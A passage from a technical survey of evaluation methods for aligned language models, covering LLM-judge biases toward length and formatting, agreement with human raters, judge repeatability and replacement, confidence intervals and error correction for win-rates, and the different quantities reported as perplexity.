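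The spread shrinks from 41 points to 10 for GPT-4 Turbo and almost vanishes for Mixtral. It barely changes for the older GPT-4, from 13.8 points to 12.2, and grows slightly for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Dubois and colleagues report that the spread fell from 25% to 10%, but they measure it relative to each model's score, and the correction roughly doubled the weaker models' scores. Some of the remaining spread may reflect real differences in quality, if weaker models leave out necessary content when told to be brief.

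The correction also changed the leaderboard. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 rose 20 places, while a Mistral model trained with DPO and sampled with best-of-16, whose answers were more than twice as long, fell eight. The leaderboard's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by human votes, rose from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, although with so few models the improvement narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.07).

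Length still affects the corrected score. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) shifted a single model's length-controlled win-rate between 23% and 29% by changing only the target length it was given. The correction is also hard to apply in a small experiment. Dubois and colleagues estimated the difficulty of each instruction from the results of more than 120 models, and a paper that compares two methods on 100 prompts has no comparable data.

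### The case for letting length count

Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) argue in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* that a longer answer may win because it tells the reader more, in which case correcting for length also removes part of the quality. They split an answer's quality into desirability, which includes qualities such as correctness and consistency and does not depend on length, and information mass, which increases with length. They then asked people to compare concise and detailed GPT-4 answers with GPT-4's standard ones.

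| Answers | People | GPT-4, raw | GPT-4, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8% | 16.0% | 35.2% |
| Detailed | 61.6% | 65.8% | 54.1% |

The raw win-rate is closer to people's choices in both rows. The usual reply is that the corrected win-rate estimates how the answers would compare at equal length, which Dubois and colleagues list as a simplifying assumption that users may not share. People's choices are also a doubtful standard here, since Wu and Aji found that crowdworkers and experts favoured longer answers too. These results do not contradict the corrected win-rate's higher correlation with Chatbot Arena, because a correction can improve the ranking of many different models while understating how much people like detail from one of them.

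Hu and colleagues prefer to match lengths before judging. They generate baseline answers in five length bands and compare each answer with the baseline from its own band. This brought GPT-4's win-rates within about one point of those from human judges. DPO had made the Tülu 2 models' answers about 40% longer, so they used matching to check whether its wins came from length. For the 7-billion-parameter model, DPO added 4.7 points to the ordinary win-rate and 3.2 to the length-matched one. For the 70-billion-parameter model, it added 8.3 and 7.0. Most of the improvement therefore remained after matching, but a method whose only merit was fuller answers would show little improvement on this measure.

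### Near-zero correlations in 2026

Norman and colleagues audited 21 judges for length bias, which they measured as the Pearson correlation between the difference in the two answers' lengths and the verdict. All 21 scored below 0.011, with GPT-4.1 at 0.0026 and GPT-5.4 at 0.0018. They conclude that length bias no longer needs to be a leading concern with standard pairwise prompts, but caution that they tested only one prompt and one measure.

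That measure can miss a bias toward length because it does not hold quality fixed. Long answers that win because they are thorough can cancel out long answers that lose because they ramble, even if the judge overrates padding every time. The measure also assumes a straight-line relationship, which gives a few very large differences in length a great deal of influence. With 2,391 pairs and no relationship, chance would typically put the correlation about 0.02 away from zero, so the difference between a judge at 0.001 and one at 0.010 is not meaningful. Values this low are also a little surprising for judges that mostly agree with people, since length affects people's preferences.

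Soumik's April 2026 study tested padding directly with 50 pairs in which one answer was an expanded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long, with no new facts. An unbiased judge should call each pair a tie. The padding score is the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one. Five judges appear in both studies.

| Judge | Correlation (Norman and colleagues) | Padding score (Soumik) |
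|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0011 | +0.44 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.0025 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.0009 | +0.24 |
| GPT-4o | 0.0031 | −0.04 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.0035 | −0.12 |

The three judges that favour padding also have the lowest correlations. With 50 pairs, the scores for GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 are indistinguishable from zero. All five judges favoured length when it added content. When Soumik cut complete answers to about 40% of their length, the judges chose the complete version in 88% to 100% of cases.

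Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, also found that padding had an effect, ranging from 0.547 for Qwen3-1.7B to about 0.13 for recent MiniMax models. Length bias therefore varies by judge and has not disappeared. GPT-5.4 was in neither padding test, and its near-zero correlation doesn't show how it would respond to padding. None of the prompting strategies that Soumik tried reduced the bias in every judge.

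### Formatting, tone and polish

Soumik found a larger effect for formatting than for length or order. The test compared plain prose with the same content in markdown, the notation that chatbots use for headings, bold type and bullet points. On the same scale as the padding score, the preference for markdown was +0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, +0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, +0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4, +0.40 for Llama 3.3 70B and +0.10 for GPT-4o. Markdown can make an answer easier to read, so Soumik had two people judge 30 of the pairs. They chose markdown 57% of the time, while GPT-4o chose it 53% of the time and the other four models 73% to 97%. The human check was small, but the gap between the two people and those four models is wide.

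An alignment method that teaches a model to use bullet points could gain many wins this way without improving the content of its answers. Asking the judge to reason step by step before giving its verdict lowered the preference to +0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and +0.49 for Claude Sonnet 4. Stripping the formatting from both answers would remove the difference, but also any help the formatting gave the reader.

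*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested whether judges are also swayed by phrases that signal how sure the writer is. Every judge, including GPT-4o, marked answers down for containing them, and more heavily when the phrases expressed doubt. Training a model to admit uncertainty honestly may therefore lower its win-rate.

GPT-4 can even favor fluency over correctness. In Wu and Aji's 2023 experiment, it rated fluent answers with several major factual errors at 861 and correct answers with the grammatical mistakes of an intermediate English learner at 771. The experts preferred the correct answers, rating them at 1108 and the fluent but inaccurate ones at 892.

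Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, found a similar pattern in newer judges. They asked four judges, including GPT-4o, to rate answers on five criteria and overall. Across the models they tested, the overall rating correlated at 0.999 with the style rating, 0.88 with correctness and 0.11 with conciseness. This alone doesn't show that style drives the verdict, because a judge could form one impression and base every rating on it. Their second experiment is better evidence. They altered one model's answers and had GPT-4o-mini judge them again. Changing one important fact in each answer lowered the model's score by 13%, compressing the answers lowered it by 63%, and making them sarcastic lowered it by 96%. These changes are not equally large, since sarcasm affects a whole answer and a false fact affects one part. But some of the false facts were reversals,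 such as "never" for "always", which would badly mislead a reader who relied on them. Automatic benchmarks have also given high win-rates to uninformative output.

Wu and Aji's remedy was to have the judge rate accuracy, helpfulness and language independently, which made GPT-4 noticeably better at penalising factual errors. Feuer and colleagues also listed separate criteria but asked for all the ratings and an overall preference together, and the judges still favoured style. Independent ratings produce several win-rates instead of one, so researchers then have to decide how to weigh grammatical mistakes against false statements.

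## Agreement with people, repeatability and error bars

A judge with none of these biases could still disagree with people, or give a different verdict the next day. The case for using GPT-4 as a judge rests on a few studies from 2023 that found it agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other. That finding is weaker than it sounds. The error bars on a win-rate also need to include uncertainty from the judge as well as from the sample of prompts.

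### The human studies

Zheng and colleagues ran the best-known study. Six models, from LLaMA-13B to GPT-4, answered the 80 MT-Bench questions, and 58 people, mostly graduate students, compared the answers in pairs. Each person judged at least 20 questions, which gave about 3,000 votes. GPT-4 judged every pair in both orders, and a verdict that changed with the order counted as a tie. Agreement is the probability that two randomly chosen voters give the same verdict on a randomly chosen question. The table shows the results for the first part of each question.

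| Voters | Ties included | Ties excluded |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and a person | 66% | 85% |
| Two people | 63% | 81% |
| Chance | 33% | 50% |

The 85% agreement figure is based on 859 of 1,343 votes. The others were excluded because somebody called a tie or GPT-4 reversed its verdict. Excluding them makes an unstable judge look more reliable. On a separate sample of about 3,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, GPT-3.5 agreed with people on 83% of untied comparisons and GPT-4 on 87%. With ties and reversals included, the figures were 54% and 64%, so the gap between the two judges grew from 4 points to 10.

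The human figure of 81% is also a low standard for a judge. If three people vote A, A and B, only one of the three pairs of voters agrees, but a judge that picks A agrees with two of the three voters. Zheng and colleagues therefore also compared individuals with the majority vote and treated the result, 90%, as the upper limit for any judge. GPT-4's 85% was four points above the human figure but five points below this limit.

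Agreement also rose with the gap in quality between the models, from about 70% for closely matched models to nearly 100% for very unequal ones. Alignment papers often compare two versions of the same model, so the lower end of this range is the better guide for them.

When voters disagreed with GPT-4, the researchers showed them its explanation. The voters called it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. GPT-4 may have noticed something they had missed, or its explanation may have persuaded them because it was fluent.

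The human study in the DPO paper was smaller. Rafailov and colleagues compared summaries from three methods with those from a single baseline, a PPO model at temperature 0. The table gives GPT-4's results with the prompt that also listed conciseness as a criterion.

| Method | GPT-4 win-rate | Human win-rate | GPT-4–human agreement | Human–human agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 54% | 58% | 67% | 65% |
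| Supervised fine-tuning | 32% | 43% | 79% | – |
| PPO at temperature 1 | 12% | 17% | 85% | 87% |

GPT-4 ranked the three methods in the same order as people did, which supports using it to rank them. But its win-rate for supervised fine-tuning was 11 points lower than the human win-rate, even though it agreed with people on 79% of those comparisons, so a high agreement rate does not guarantee an accurate win-rate.

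### Agreement beyond chance

Two raters who both nearly always prefer the same method will agree often even if neither reads the answers. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected if each rater kept the same proportions of verdicts but assigned them at random. A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

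In the bottom row of the DPO table, GPT-4 chose the temperature-1 PPO summaries 12% of the time and people chose them 17% of the time. Random verdicts at those rates would agree 75% of the time (0.12 × 0.17 + 0.88 × 0.83), so the observed 85% agreement gives a kappa of only 0.40. In the DPO row, chance agreement is 51% and kappa is 0.33. The two rows are therefore close in kappa despite an 18-point difference in raw agreement. Kappa between two people is about 0.28 for DPO and 0.54 for PPO at temperature 1. GPT-4 thus agreed with people about as well as they agreed with each other on DPO, where the win rate was near even, but less well on PPO, where it was lopsided.

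Agreement between people can be too low to be a useful standard for GPT-4. *Optimizing Language Models for Human Preferences is a Causal Inference Problem* (2024) compared GPT-4 with people recruited online, using Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters. Kappa was 0.219 between people and GPT-4 and 0.170 between people, and the paper concluded that GPT-4 was a reasonable substitute. But the people hardly agreed with each other, so there was little shared preference to compare GPT-4 against.

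Norman and colleagues computed kappa for the 21 judges in their 2026 audit. GPT-4.1 agreed with people on 83% of untied MT-Bench comparisons but had a kappa of 0.45. Every judge's kappa was 34 to 41 points below its raw agreement, and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest kappa, at 0.51. The auditors conclude that raw agreement greatly overstates how well judges discriminate.

Chance agreement probably explains only part of the gap between 83% raw agreement and a kappa of 0.45. With two equally common verdicts, 83% agreement would give a kappa of 0.66. The raw figure leaves out ties, but the kappa most likely includes them. With three equally common verdicts, a kappa of 0.45 corresponds to 63% agreement, close to the 66% that Zheng and colleagues found for GPT-4 on MT-Bench with ties included. They also found 63% agreement between two people, which by the same calculation gives human experts a kappa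 of about 0.45. GPT-4.1's kappa is modest, but the MT-Bench results give little reason to think that another person would have done better.

In their study of changing judges, Yang and colleagues compared the best judge with human annotators on PandaLM, a broad set of pairwise comparisons. The judge's kappa was 0.753, below the human ceiling of 0.920.

### Preferred answers and correct answers

People can prefer a wrong answer, so agreement with them does not show that a judge can spot mistakes. Zheng and colleagues tested GPT-4 on ten mathematics questions, presenting each pair of answers in both orders. It judged an incorrect answer to be correct in 14 of 20 trials, sometimes on problems it could solve when asked separately. Giving it a reference answer it had written beforehand cut the failures to three.

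*JudgeBench* (2024) tests judges on 350 pairs in which one answer is objectively correct. GPT-4o chose correctly in 56.6% of them, where guessing would give 50%, even though the prompt told it to write its own answer first. Norman and colleagues used a different prompt, left out ties, and found 66.7% for the same model. In their results, a judge's rank on MT-Bench was a poor predictor of its rank on JudgeBench.

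| Judge | MT-Bench kappa | MT-Bench rank | JudgeBench kappa | JudgeBench rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.489 | 2 | 0.875 | 1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.465 | 5 | 0.283 | 20 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.457 | 7 | 0.606 | 9 |
| GPT-4o | 0.451 | 8 | 0.309 | 18 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.451 | 9 | 0.487 | 14 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.430 | 17 | 0.715 | 5 |

Some of the changes in rank are noise. All 21 judges score between 0.376 and 0.511 on MT-Bench, and adjacent judges are less than 0.01 apart on average, so small differences can move a judge several places. The same judges range from 0.271 to 0.875 on JudgeBench. OpenAI's three models are indistinguishable on MT-Bench, but on JudgeBench each is clearly better than its predecessor. Replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5.4 might therefore change little in a paper that compares the tone of chatbot replies, but GPT-4o's verdicts are weak evidence in a paper whose answers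 contain checkable facts or calculations.

### Asking the same judge again

*The Coin Flip Judge?*, from June 2026, gave GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini the same comparisons 50 times each, at the default temperature of 1. Across 29 tasks, an average of 13.6% of the verdicts on a task differed from the majority verdict. The study shuffled the answer order between trials, so position bias may account for some of the reversals, but this figure is not the same as the flip rate for swapped answers.

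Two runs disagree more often than 13.6% of the time, because either one can go against the majority. On a task where 13.6% of verdicts go against the majority, two runs disagree with probability 2 × 0.136 × 0.864, or 23%. For half the tasks, the share of verdicts against the majority was no more than 4% for GPT-4o-mini and 6% for GPT-4.1-mini, but each judge had eight tasks above 20%. Coding, writing and reasoning tended to be the least stable.

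Lowering the temperature to 0 reduced the average reversal rate to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Small numerical differences on the provider's servers probably cause the remaining reversals. Rewording the prompt had a larger effect. When the study tried two versions of its judging prompt with the same meaning on ten tasks, the majority verdict changed in 5 of 20 cases. Taking more votes with one prompt would not reveal this sensitivity to wording.

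The study is small, and its author describes it as a stress test. Both judges are cheap models from one company. The two answers were deliberately close in quality, and each judge's average scores for them differed by less than 0.4 points out of 10. The reversal rate would be lower for methods that differ more. With 29 tasks, the 95% interval for GPT-4o-mini's average reversal rate runs from 7.7% to 19.4%.

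A judge can also be consistently wrong. One that always picked the first answer, for example, would be perfectly repeatable. Norman and colleagues measured test-retest reliability, which is how well a judge agrees with itself over repeated runs at temperature 0, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Qwen 3 8B had the highest reliability on MT-Bench, 0.992, but it also had the strongest position bias of all 21 judges and one of the lowest kappas on JudgeBench.

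### Changing the judge

Replacing a judge with a newer one can change a win-rate even if the answers stay the same. In July 2026, Yang and colleagues measured how accurately different judges matched human labels on four datasets. They compared Alibaba's Qwen3 models, from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and successive releases of MiniMax's M2 model. Only two of the 18 single-step upgrades brought a statistically reliable gain in accuracy, and both were from the smallest Qwen3 model to the next size up.

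No judge was best on every dataset. GLM-5.1 led on LLMBar with 90% accuracy, MiniMax M2.7 led on PandaLM with 86%, and mimo-v2-pro led on votes from Chatbot Arena with 74%. Even two equally accurate judges could give different results. If each is right on 74% of pairs, they could in principle give opposite verdicts on as many as 52%, and one might favor the new method where the other favors the baseline.

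Researchers who use GPT-4 will have to change judges because OpenAI is shutting down the older models. A snapshot is a dated version of a model that is meant to stay fixed. The table combines the dates in OpenAI's *Deprecations* with those in its newer list, which includes notices up to November 2026.

| Model | Snapshot | Shutdown date |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 26 March 2026 |
| GPT-4 | June 2023 | 23 October 2026 |
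| GPT-4 Turbo | January 2024 preview | 26 March 2026 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | April 2024 | 23 October 2026 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 23 October 2026 |
| GPT-4o | August and November 2024 | 14 January 2027 |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | 14 January 2027 |

The November 2023 preview of GPT-4 Turbo is listed under both 2026 shutdown dates. The GPT-4 models still available in early December 2026 are the two later GPT-4o snapshots, GPT-4.1 and their "mini" versions, all for about six more weeks. OpenAI recommends GPT-6 Luna as the replacement and may offer some customers dedicated capacity after a shutdown. Even so, most researchers can no longer call the model used to judge the DPO experiments in May 2023.

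Nobody can therefore add a new method to a 2023 results table and get a comparable number. If a paper reports 61% from GPT-4 and a later one reports 66% from GPT-6 Luna, the five-point difference could come from the method or the judge. Fixing this means having one current judge compare all the methods again. This requires the original answers, so a paper that published only percentages can't be used. Until mid-January, researchers who relied on GPT-4.1 can still run it and its successor on the same pairs to measure how much their judgments differ.

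Judges with downloadable weights avoid the problem, since anyone can keep a copy. Models that run only on a company's servers may change even before the company retires them. Norman and colleagues warn that providers sometimes update such models without notice.

### Sampling error

Even a perfect judge sees only a sample of prompts. Score each untied verdict 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and let p be the probability of a win on a randomly chosen prompt. One verdict has variance

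p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p).

Averaging n independent verdicts divides the variance by n, so the standard error of the win-rate is

SE = √( p(1 − p) / n ).

In the earlier example of 150 wins, 90 losses and 60 ties, dropping the ties leaves 240 verdicts and a win-rate of 62.5%. The standard error is √(0.625 × 0.375 / 240), or 3.1 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, so it runs from about 56% to 69%. Counting ties as half a win gives 60%, with a 95% interval of plus or minus 4.9 points. Both intervals exclude 50%, so the method probably does beat its baseline under this judge, but the size of the advantage is uncertain.

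For a win-rate near 50%, the 95% margin of error is about 14 points either way with 50 prompts, 10 with 100, 6 with 300 and 3 with 1,000. Halving the margin takes four times as many prompts. A researcher needs about 780 untied verdicts to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a true win-rate of 55% from 50%, which is more than many alignment papers collect.

Comparing two methods through a shared baseline is harder still. If each has 240 untied verdicts and a win-rate near 62.5%, and the two samples are independent, the margin for the difference is 8.7 points. When both methods answer the same prompts, the researcher can take the difference prompt by prompt, which usually narrows the margin because a prompt that is hard for one method tends to be hard for the other. These margins account only for the choice of prompts. Training the model again from a different random start might change the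 win-rate, and researchers can't estimate the size of that change from one trained model, however many verdicts they collect.

### Why more votes do not replace more prompts

Judging every pair three times turns 240 verdicts into 720, and the formula would then give a margin of 3.5 points instead of 6.1. That is too narrow, because three verdicts on the same pair are not independent. Let pᵢ be the probability that the judge prefers the method on prompt i. With n prompts and K verdicts on each, the variance of the win-rate is

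V/n + W/(nK),

where V is the variance of pᵢ from prompt to prompt and W is the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), the judge's own randomness. Extra votes shrink only the second term.

The results of *The Coin Flip Judge?* suggest a W of about 0.11 at temperature 1. With a 62.5% win-rate, that leaves about 0.12 for V. On 240 prompts, taking three votes per prompt instead of one reduces the margin of error from 6.1 points to 5.1, and unlimited votes would reduce it to 4.5. Single votes on 720 different prompts take as many judge calls as three votes on 240, but reduce the margin to 3.5. At temperature 0 the randomness is much smaller, so repeated votes help even less. They are still useful for finding pairs on which the judge's verdict is unstable.

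Repeated votes don't improve accuracy much either, since a judge tends to repeat its mistakes. Yang and colleagues had each judge vote several times and measured the correlation between the errors in its votes. It was 0.94 to 0.97 for the Qwen3 models on LLMBar and 0.66 to 0.71 for the MiniMax models. K votes with correlation ρ carry as much information as K / (1 + (K − 1)ρ) independent votes, so with ρ at 0.95, five votes are equivalent to 1.04 independent ones. The smallest Qwen3 model was right 46.3% of the time with one vote and 48.2% with five.

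Panels of different models share mistakes too. In *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026) found that the majority verdict of 17 judges disagreed with the human label on 34% of Chatbot Arena comparisons. Some of those labels are one person's debatable choice, so the panel was not necessarily wrong each time. But they point out that models with similar training data can agree for the same wrong reason, and a near-unanimous panel then gives false confidence. Their risk score combines the panel's uncertainty, its internal mismatches and its sensitivity to changes such as swapped answers. Even in the half of the comparisons with the lowest risk scores, the panel disagreed with the human label 19.5% of the time.

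### Correcting for the judge's errors

Two numbers describe the judge's errors, which a larger sample does not remove. Sensitivity is the probability that the judge picks the new method when people prefer it, and specificity is the probability that it picks the baseline when people prefer that. If people prefer the new method on a share θ of the prompts, the judge's win-rate comes from correct verdicts for the method plus mistaken ones:

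observed = θ · sensitivity + (1 − θ) · (1 − specificity).

Solving for θ gives

θ = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Suppose the judged win-rate is 60%. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are both 0.83, the true win-rate is 0.43 / 0.66, or 65.2%. If they are 0.90 and 0.76, it is 0.36 / 0.66, or 54.5%. In both cases the judge agrees with people on about 83% of comparisons, so a reader can't tell from the agreement rate alone whether 60% is too low or too high.

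If the judge makes errors at the same rate in both directions, the win-rate moves toward 50% but the same method stays ahead. Unequal error rates can change which method is ahead. For example, if the judge is right 90% of the time when the method's answer is better but only 76% of the time when the baseline's is better, a method exactly as good as its baseline gets a win-rate of 57%. Shuffling the order of the answers prevents position bias from favoring one method, but a preference for length or formatting still can.

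In the DPO study, the published percentages for supervised fine-tuning imply that GPT-4 had a sensitivity of about 0.63 and a specificity of about 0.91. GPT-4 missed more than a third of the cases in which people preferred the fine-tuned model's summary but rarely made the opposite mistake, so the model's win rate was 32% when judged by GPT-4 and 43% when judged by people.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes estimating both numbers from a calibration set, a small sample that people and the judge have both labelled. It was written for answers that are simply correct or incorrect, but the method carries over to wins and losses. Its confidence intervals cover the uncertainty in the calibration set as well as in the test set. For a calibration set with m₁ pairs on which people preferred the method and m₀ on which they preferred the baseline, the usual approximation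 for the variance of the corrected rate is

[ p(1 − p)/n + θ² · q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁ + (1 − θ)² · q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ ] / (q₁ + q₀ − 1)²,

where p is the observed win-rate, q₁ is sensitivity and q₀ is specificity.

Correcting a win-rate for GPT-4's errors widens its error bar considerably. For example, with an observed win-rate of 60% on 240 untied verdicts, a calibration set of 100 pairs, and estimates of 0.83 for both sensitivity and specificity, the corrected rate is 65.2%, plus or minus 14.6 points. If the 100 pairs are a random sample from the same comparison, their human labels alone would estimate the rate to within 9.3 points. Even if sensitivity and specificity were known exactly, the corrected margin would only fall to 9.4 points. Combining the human labels with GPT-4's verdicts would give a somewhat smaller margin than either source alone, but this form of correction saves human effort mainly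 when the calibration labels already exist from earlier work.

Reusing old labels assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rates in the new comparison. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against assuming this by default, and the DPO study shows how large the resulting error can be. In the comparison of DPO with PPO, GPT-4's sensitivity was about 0.68 and its specificity about 0.66. Applying those rates to GPT-4's 32% win-rate for supervised fine-tuning gives a corrected win-rate of −7%, compared with 43% from human judges. Judges make more mistakes on closer pairs, so their error rates change with the methods being compared.

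The same paper recommends publishing sensitivity, specificity and J (their sum minus 1), with a confidence interval for each. A low J makes the correction unstable because the formula divides by it. In the first example, J is 0.66, so the correction multiplies the sampling error by 1.5. In the comparison of DPO with PPO, J is about 0.34, so the error triples. Reporting J alone isn't enough, since the judges with corrected rates of 65.2% and 54.5% both had a J of 0.66.

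The paper also warns that in near-ties, even a modest bias left after correction can point to the wrong winner. If the true win rate is 49% and the remaining bias adds two points, the estimate will settle at 51%, and using more prompts will only make that wrong answer look more certain.

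## Computing perplexity, and the three quantities that carry the name

Perplexity is simple arithmetic once the text and the scoring model are fixed, so researchers who make the same choices get the same number. But they often choose differently, and papers use "perplexity" for three measurements that can move in opposite directions after the same training.

### The formula

For an answer y of m tokens to a prompt x, perplexity is

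exp( −(1/m) · Σ log p(yᵢ | x, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁) ),

where the sum runs over the m tokens and p is the probability that the scoring model gives each token after the prompt and the earlier tokens.

Suppose an answer has four tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.5. Their negative logarithms in base 2 are 1, 2, 3 and 1 bits, which average 7/4. The perplexity is 2^(7/4), or about 3.36. Natural logarithms give the same result with exp in place of the power of 2.

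A model that spreads its probability evenly over k tokens at every step has a perplexity of k. A perplexity of 3.36 means the text was as hard to predict, on average, as a fair draw from 3.36 tokens. The minimum is 1, and there is no maximum. One unlikely token can greatly raise the perplexity of a short text. If the third probability were 0.001 instead of 0.125, the perplexity would be 11.2.

The average inside the exponential is the cross-entropy between the text and the model's predictions, as Hugging Face's *Perplexity of fixed-length models*, a guide from the company behind a widely used library of language models, points out. Over many texts from one source, cross-entropy splits into two parts:

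cross-entropy = entropy of the source + KL divergence of the model from the source.

Entropy is how unpredictable the source is in itself. Perplexity can fall because the text became more predictable or because the model came to match it better. To tell which happened, a reader has to know where the text came from and which model scored it.

### Three measurements under one name

| Quantity | Text | Model that scores it | What it tests |
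|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out perplexity | Preferred answers from a dataset | Aligned model | The model |
| Outside perplexity | Aligned model's answers | A separate scoring model | The text |
| Self-perplexity | Aligned model's answers | Aligned model | How concentrated the model's distribution is |

A toy example shows how much the three perplexities can differ. Suppose every answer is a single token, and the preferred answers in a dataset are half "yes" and half "no". The starting model gives "yes" a probability of 1/2 and "no" and "maybe" 1/4 each. After alignment, "yes" has 7/8 and the other two have 1/16 each. The outside scoring model has the same probabilities as the starting model. All three perplexities are 2.83 before alignment. Afterwards, held-out perplexity is 4.28, outside perplexity is 2.18 and self-perplexity is 1.59.

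**Held-out perplexity**, which Dong and colleagues computed on about 6,000 preferred answers from HH-RLHF, uses fixed text, so any change comes from the model. It falls when the model predicts such answers better. A rise does not necessarily mean worse writing, since a model that has learned to give fuller answers than the dataset's will also assign the dataset's answers lower probability. Fine-tuning LLaMA-7B on preferred answers lowered the figure from 4.78 to 3.78, as expected after training on the same kind of text. PPO then raised it to 4.16.

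This measurement cannot show a change made only during generation. Best-of-N and similar methods leave the model's weights alone, so the model gives every held-out answer the same probability as before, and the perplexity stays the same no matter which outputs the reward model picks. The combined procedure has its own distribution, but computing an answer's probability under it would require knowing how the reward model ranks that answer among everything the model might have written. Researchers who want a perplexity for such a method normally score the text it generates.

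**Outside perplexity** uses a separate model to score the answers each method generates, and Quamar and colleagues used it for their blockwise search. Because the text changes with the method, a fall in perplexity can mean fewer garbled sentences or just more formulaic ones, and a rise can come from broken grammar or from unusual but apt wording. Their printed formula uses the symbol for the starting model, although Gemma-2-9B did the scoring. If the starting model had scored the answers, the KL part of the cross-entropy would be the same divergence that the KL penalty limits, and perplexity would partly measure how close a method had stayed to its starting model.

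**Self-perplexity** depends only on entropy, because the source and the scoring model are the same and the KL term is zero. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, call it the branching factor and contrast it with perplexity on reference text, which measures fit. They sampled 50 answers per prompt and found that alignment cut the branching factor by a factor of two to five overall, and from about 12 to 1.2 at the start of some answers. In one public set of models tested on story writing, it fell from 4.05 to 2.35 after supervised fine-tuning and to 2.17 after either DPO or PPO. Each stage's contribution to the drop varied. Supervised fine-tuning lowered the branching factor by 42.3% and DPO by 20.5% for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model, compared with 14.9% and 25.6% for the 13-billion-parameter version.

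A fall in self-perplexity means that the model has fewer plausible continuations at each step. Self-perplexity does not measure fluency, since a model that always produces the same nonsense has a self-perplexity of 1. PPO raised held-out perplexity in one of these studies and lowered self-perplexity in the other. If both results were labelled only "perplexity after PPO", they would seem to conflict.

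### The scoring model and its tokenizer

*Direct Large Language Model Alignment Through Self-Rewarding Contrastive Prompt Distillation* (Liu, Bai and colleagues, 2024) also measures perplexity with an outside model, OpenAI's GPT-3 (davinci), to check an alignment method that needs no human labels. Its figures run from 2.02 to 2.41, while those from Quamar and colleagues run from about 10 to 38. In both papers, the answers came from models with about 7 billion parameters, and the prompts included harmlessness prompts. The scoring models, tokenizers, prompts and sampling settings all differ, so the gap does not establish that one set of answers was many times more fluent.

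The choice of scoring model is also narrower than the choice of judge, because a scoring model has to provide the probability of every token rather than just a verdict. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) notes that many commercial services withhold token probabilities or severely limit access to them. In practice, this often means using a scoring model with downloadable weights.

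The tokenizer matters because perplexity is an average per token. Suppose two models give the same 160-byte text the same total probability, 2^(−120). The first model's tokenizer splits the text into 40 tokens, and the second's splits it into 30. The first model averages 3 bits per token and has a perplexity of 8, while the second averages 4 bits and has a perplexity of 16, although they predicted the text equally well.

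The usual remedy is to divide by the number of bytes, which doesn't depend on the tokenizer. Both models then score 120/160 = 0.75 bits per byte. *zip2zip* (2025), which proposes a tokenizer that adapts during generation, converts token-level perplexity to byte-level perplexity by raising it to the power 1/η, where η is the number of bytes per token. In the example, both models' perplexities become 1.68. Byte-level perplexities are much closer to 1 than token-level ones, and those in *zip2zip* lie between 1.47 and 2.00, so a reader who mistakes one for the other will be badly misled.

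Bits per byte can favor some vocabulary sizes over others, despite its reputation for neutrality. Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, tested it on untrained models that give all V tokens in their vocabulary the same probability. Such a model needs log₂ V bits for every token. A larger vocabulary cuts the text into fewer tokens but requires more bits for each one, and the two effects don't cancel. On English web text, a vocabulary of about 24,000 tokens gave the best score. The best size was 504 for Hindi and 117,000 for Russian.

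They also prove that no metric can have all three desirable properties: only the true distribution gets the best score, identical predictions get identical scores, and untrained models tie. Bits per byte has the first two, so it is a fair measure of how well a model and its tokenizer jointly predict a text, but a poor one of how much the model has learned. It also doesn't track ability closely. Across one network trained with 85 different tokenizers, the correlation between bits per byte and scores on four benchmarks ranged from +0.02 to −0.30, where a strong link would be close to −1.

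For outside perplexity, a researcher can avoid the tokenizer problem by scoring every method's answers with the same model. The problem remains for held-out perplexity and self-perplexity when the aligned models come from different families, because each model has to use its own tokenizer.

### Context, length and formatting

The formula above includes the prompt as context, but some papers leave it out. Quamar and colleagues' formula, for example, conditions each token only on the earlier tokens of the answer. The word "greenhouse" is much easier to predict after a question about greenhouses than at the start of an answer with no question before it. Without the prompt, a fluent answer to a different question can also score as well as a relevant one.

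To include the prompt correctly, the software joins it to the answer but averages only over the answer's tokens. Averaging over both is an easy mistake, and it makes the differences between methods look smaller. Suppose the prompt and the answers are equally long, the prompt's perplexity is 16, and two methods' answers have perplexities of 4 and 9. The combined perplexities are 8 and 12, so the ratio between the two methods falls from 2.25 to 1.5.

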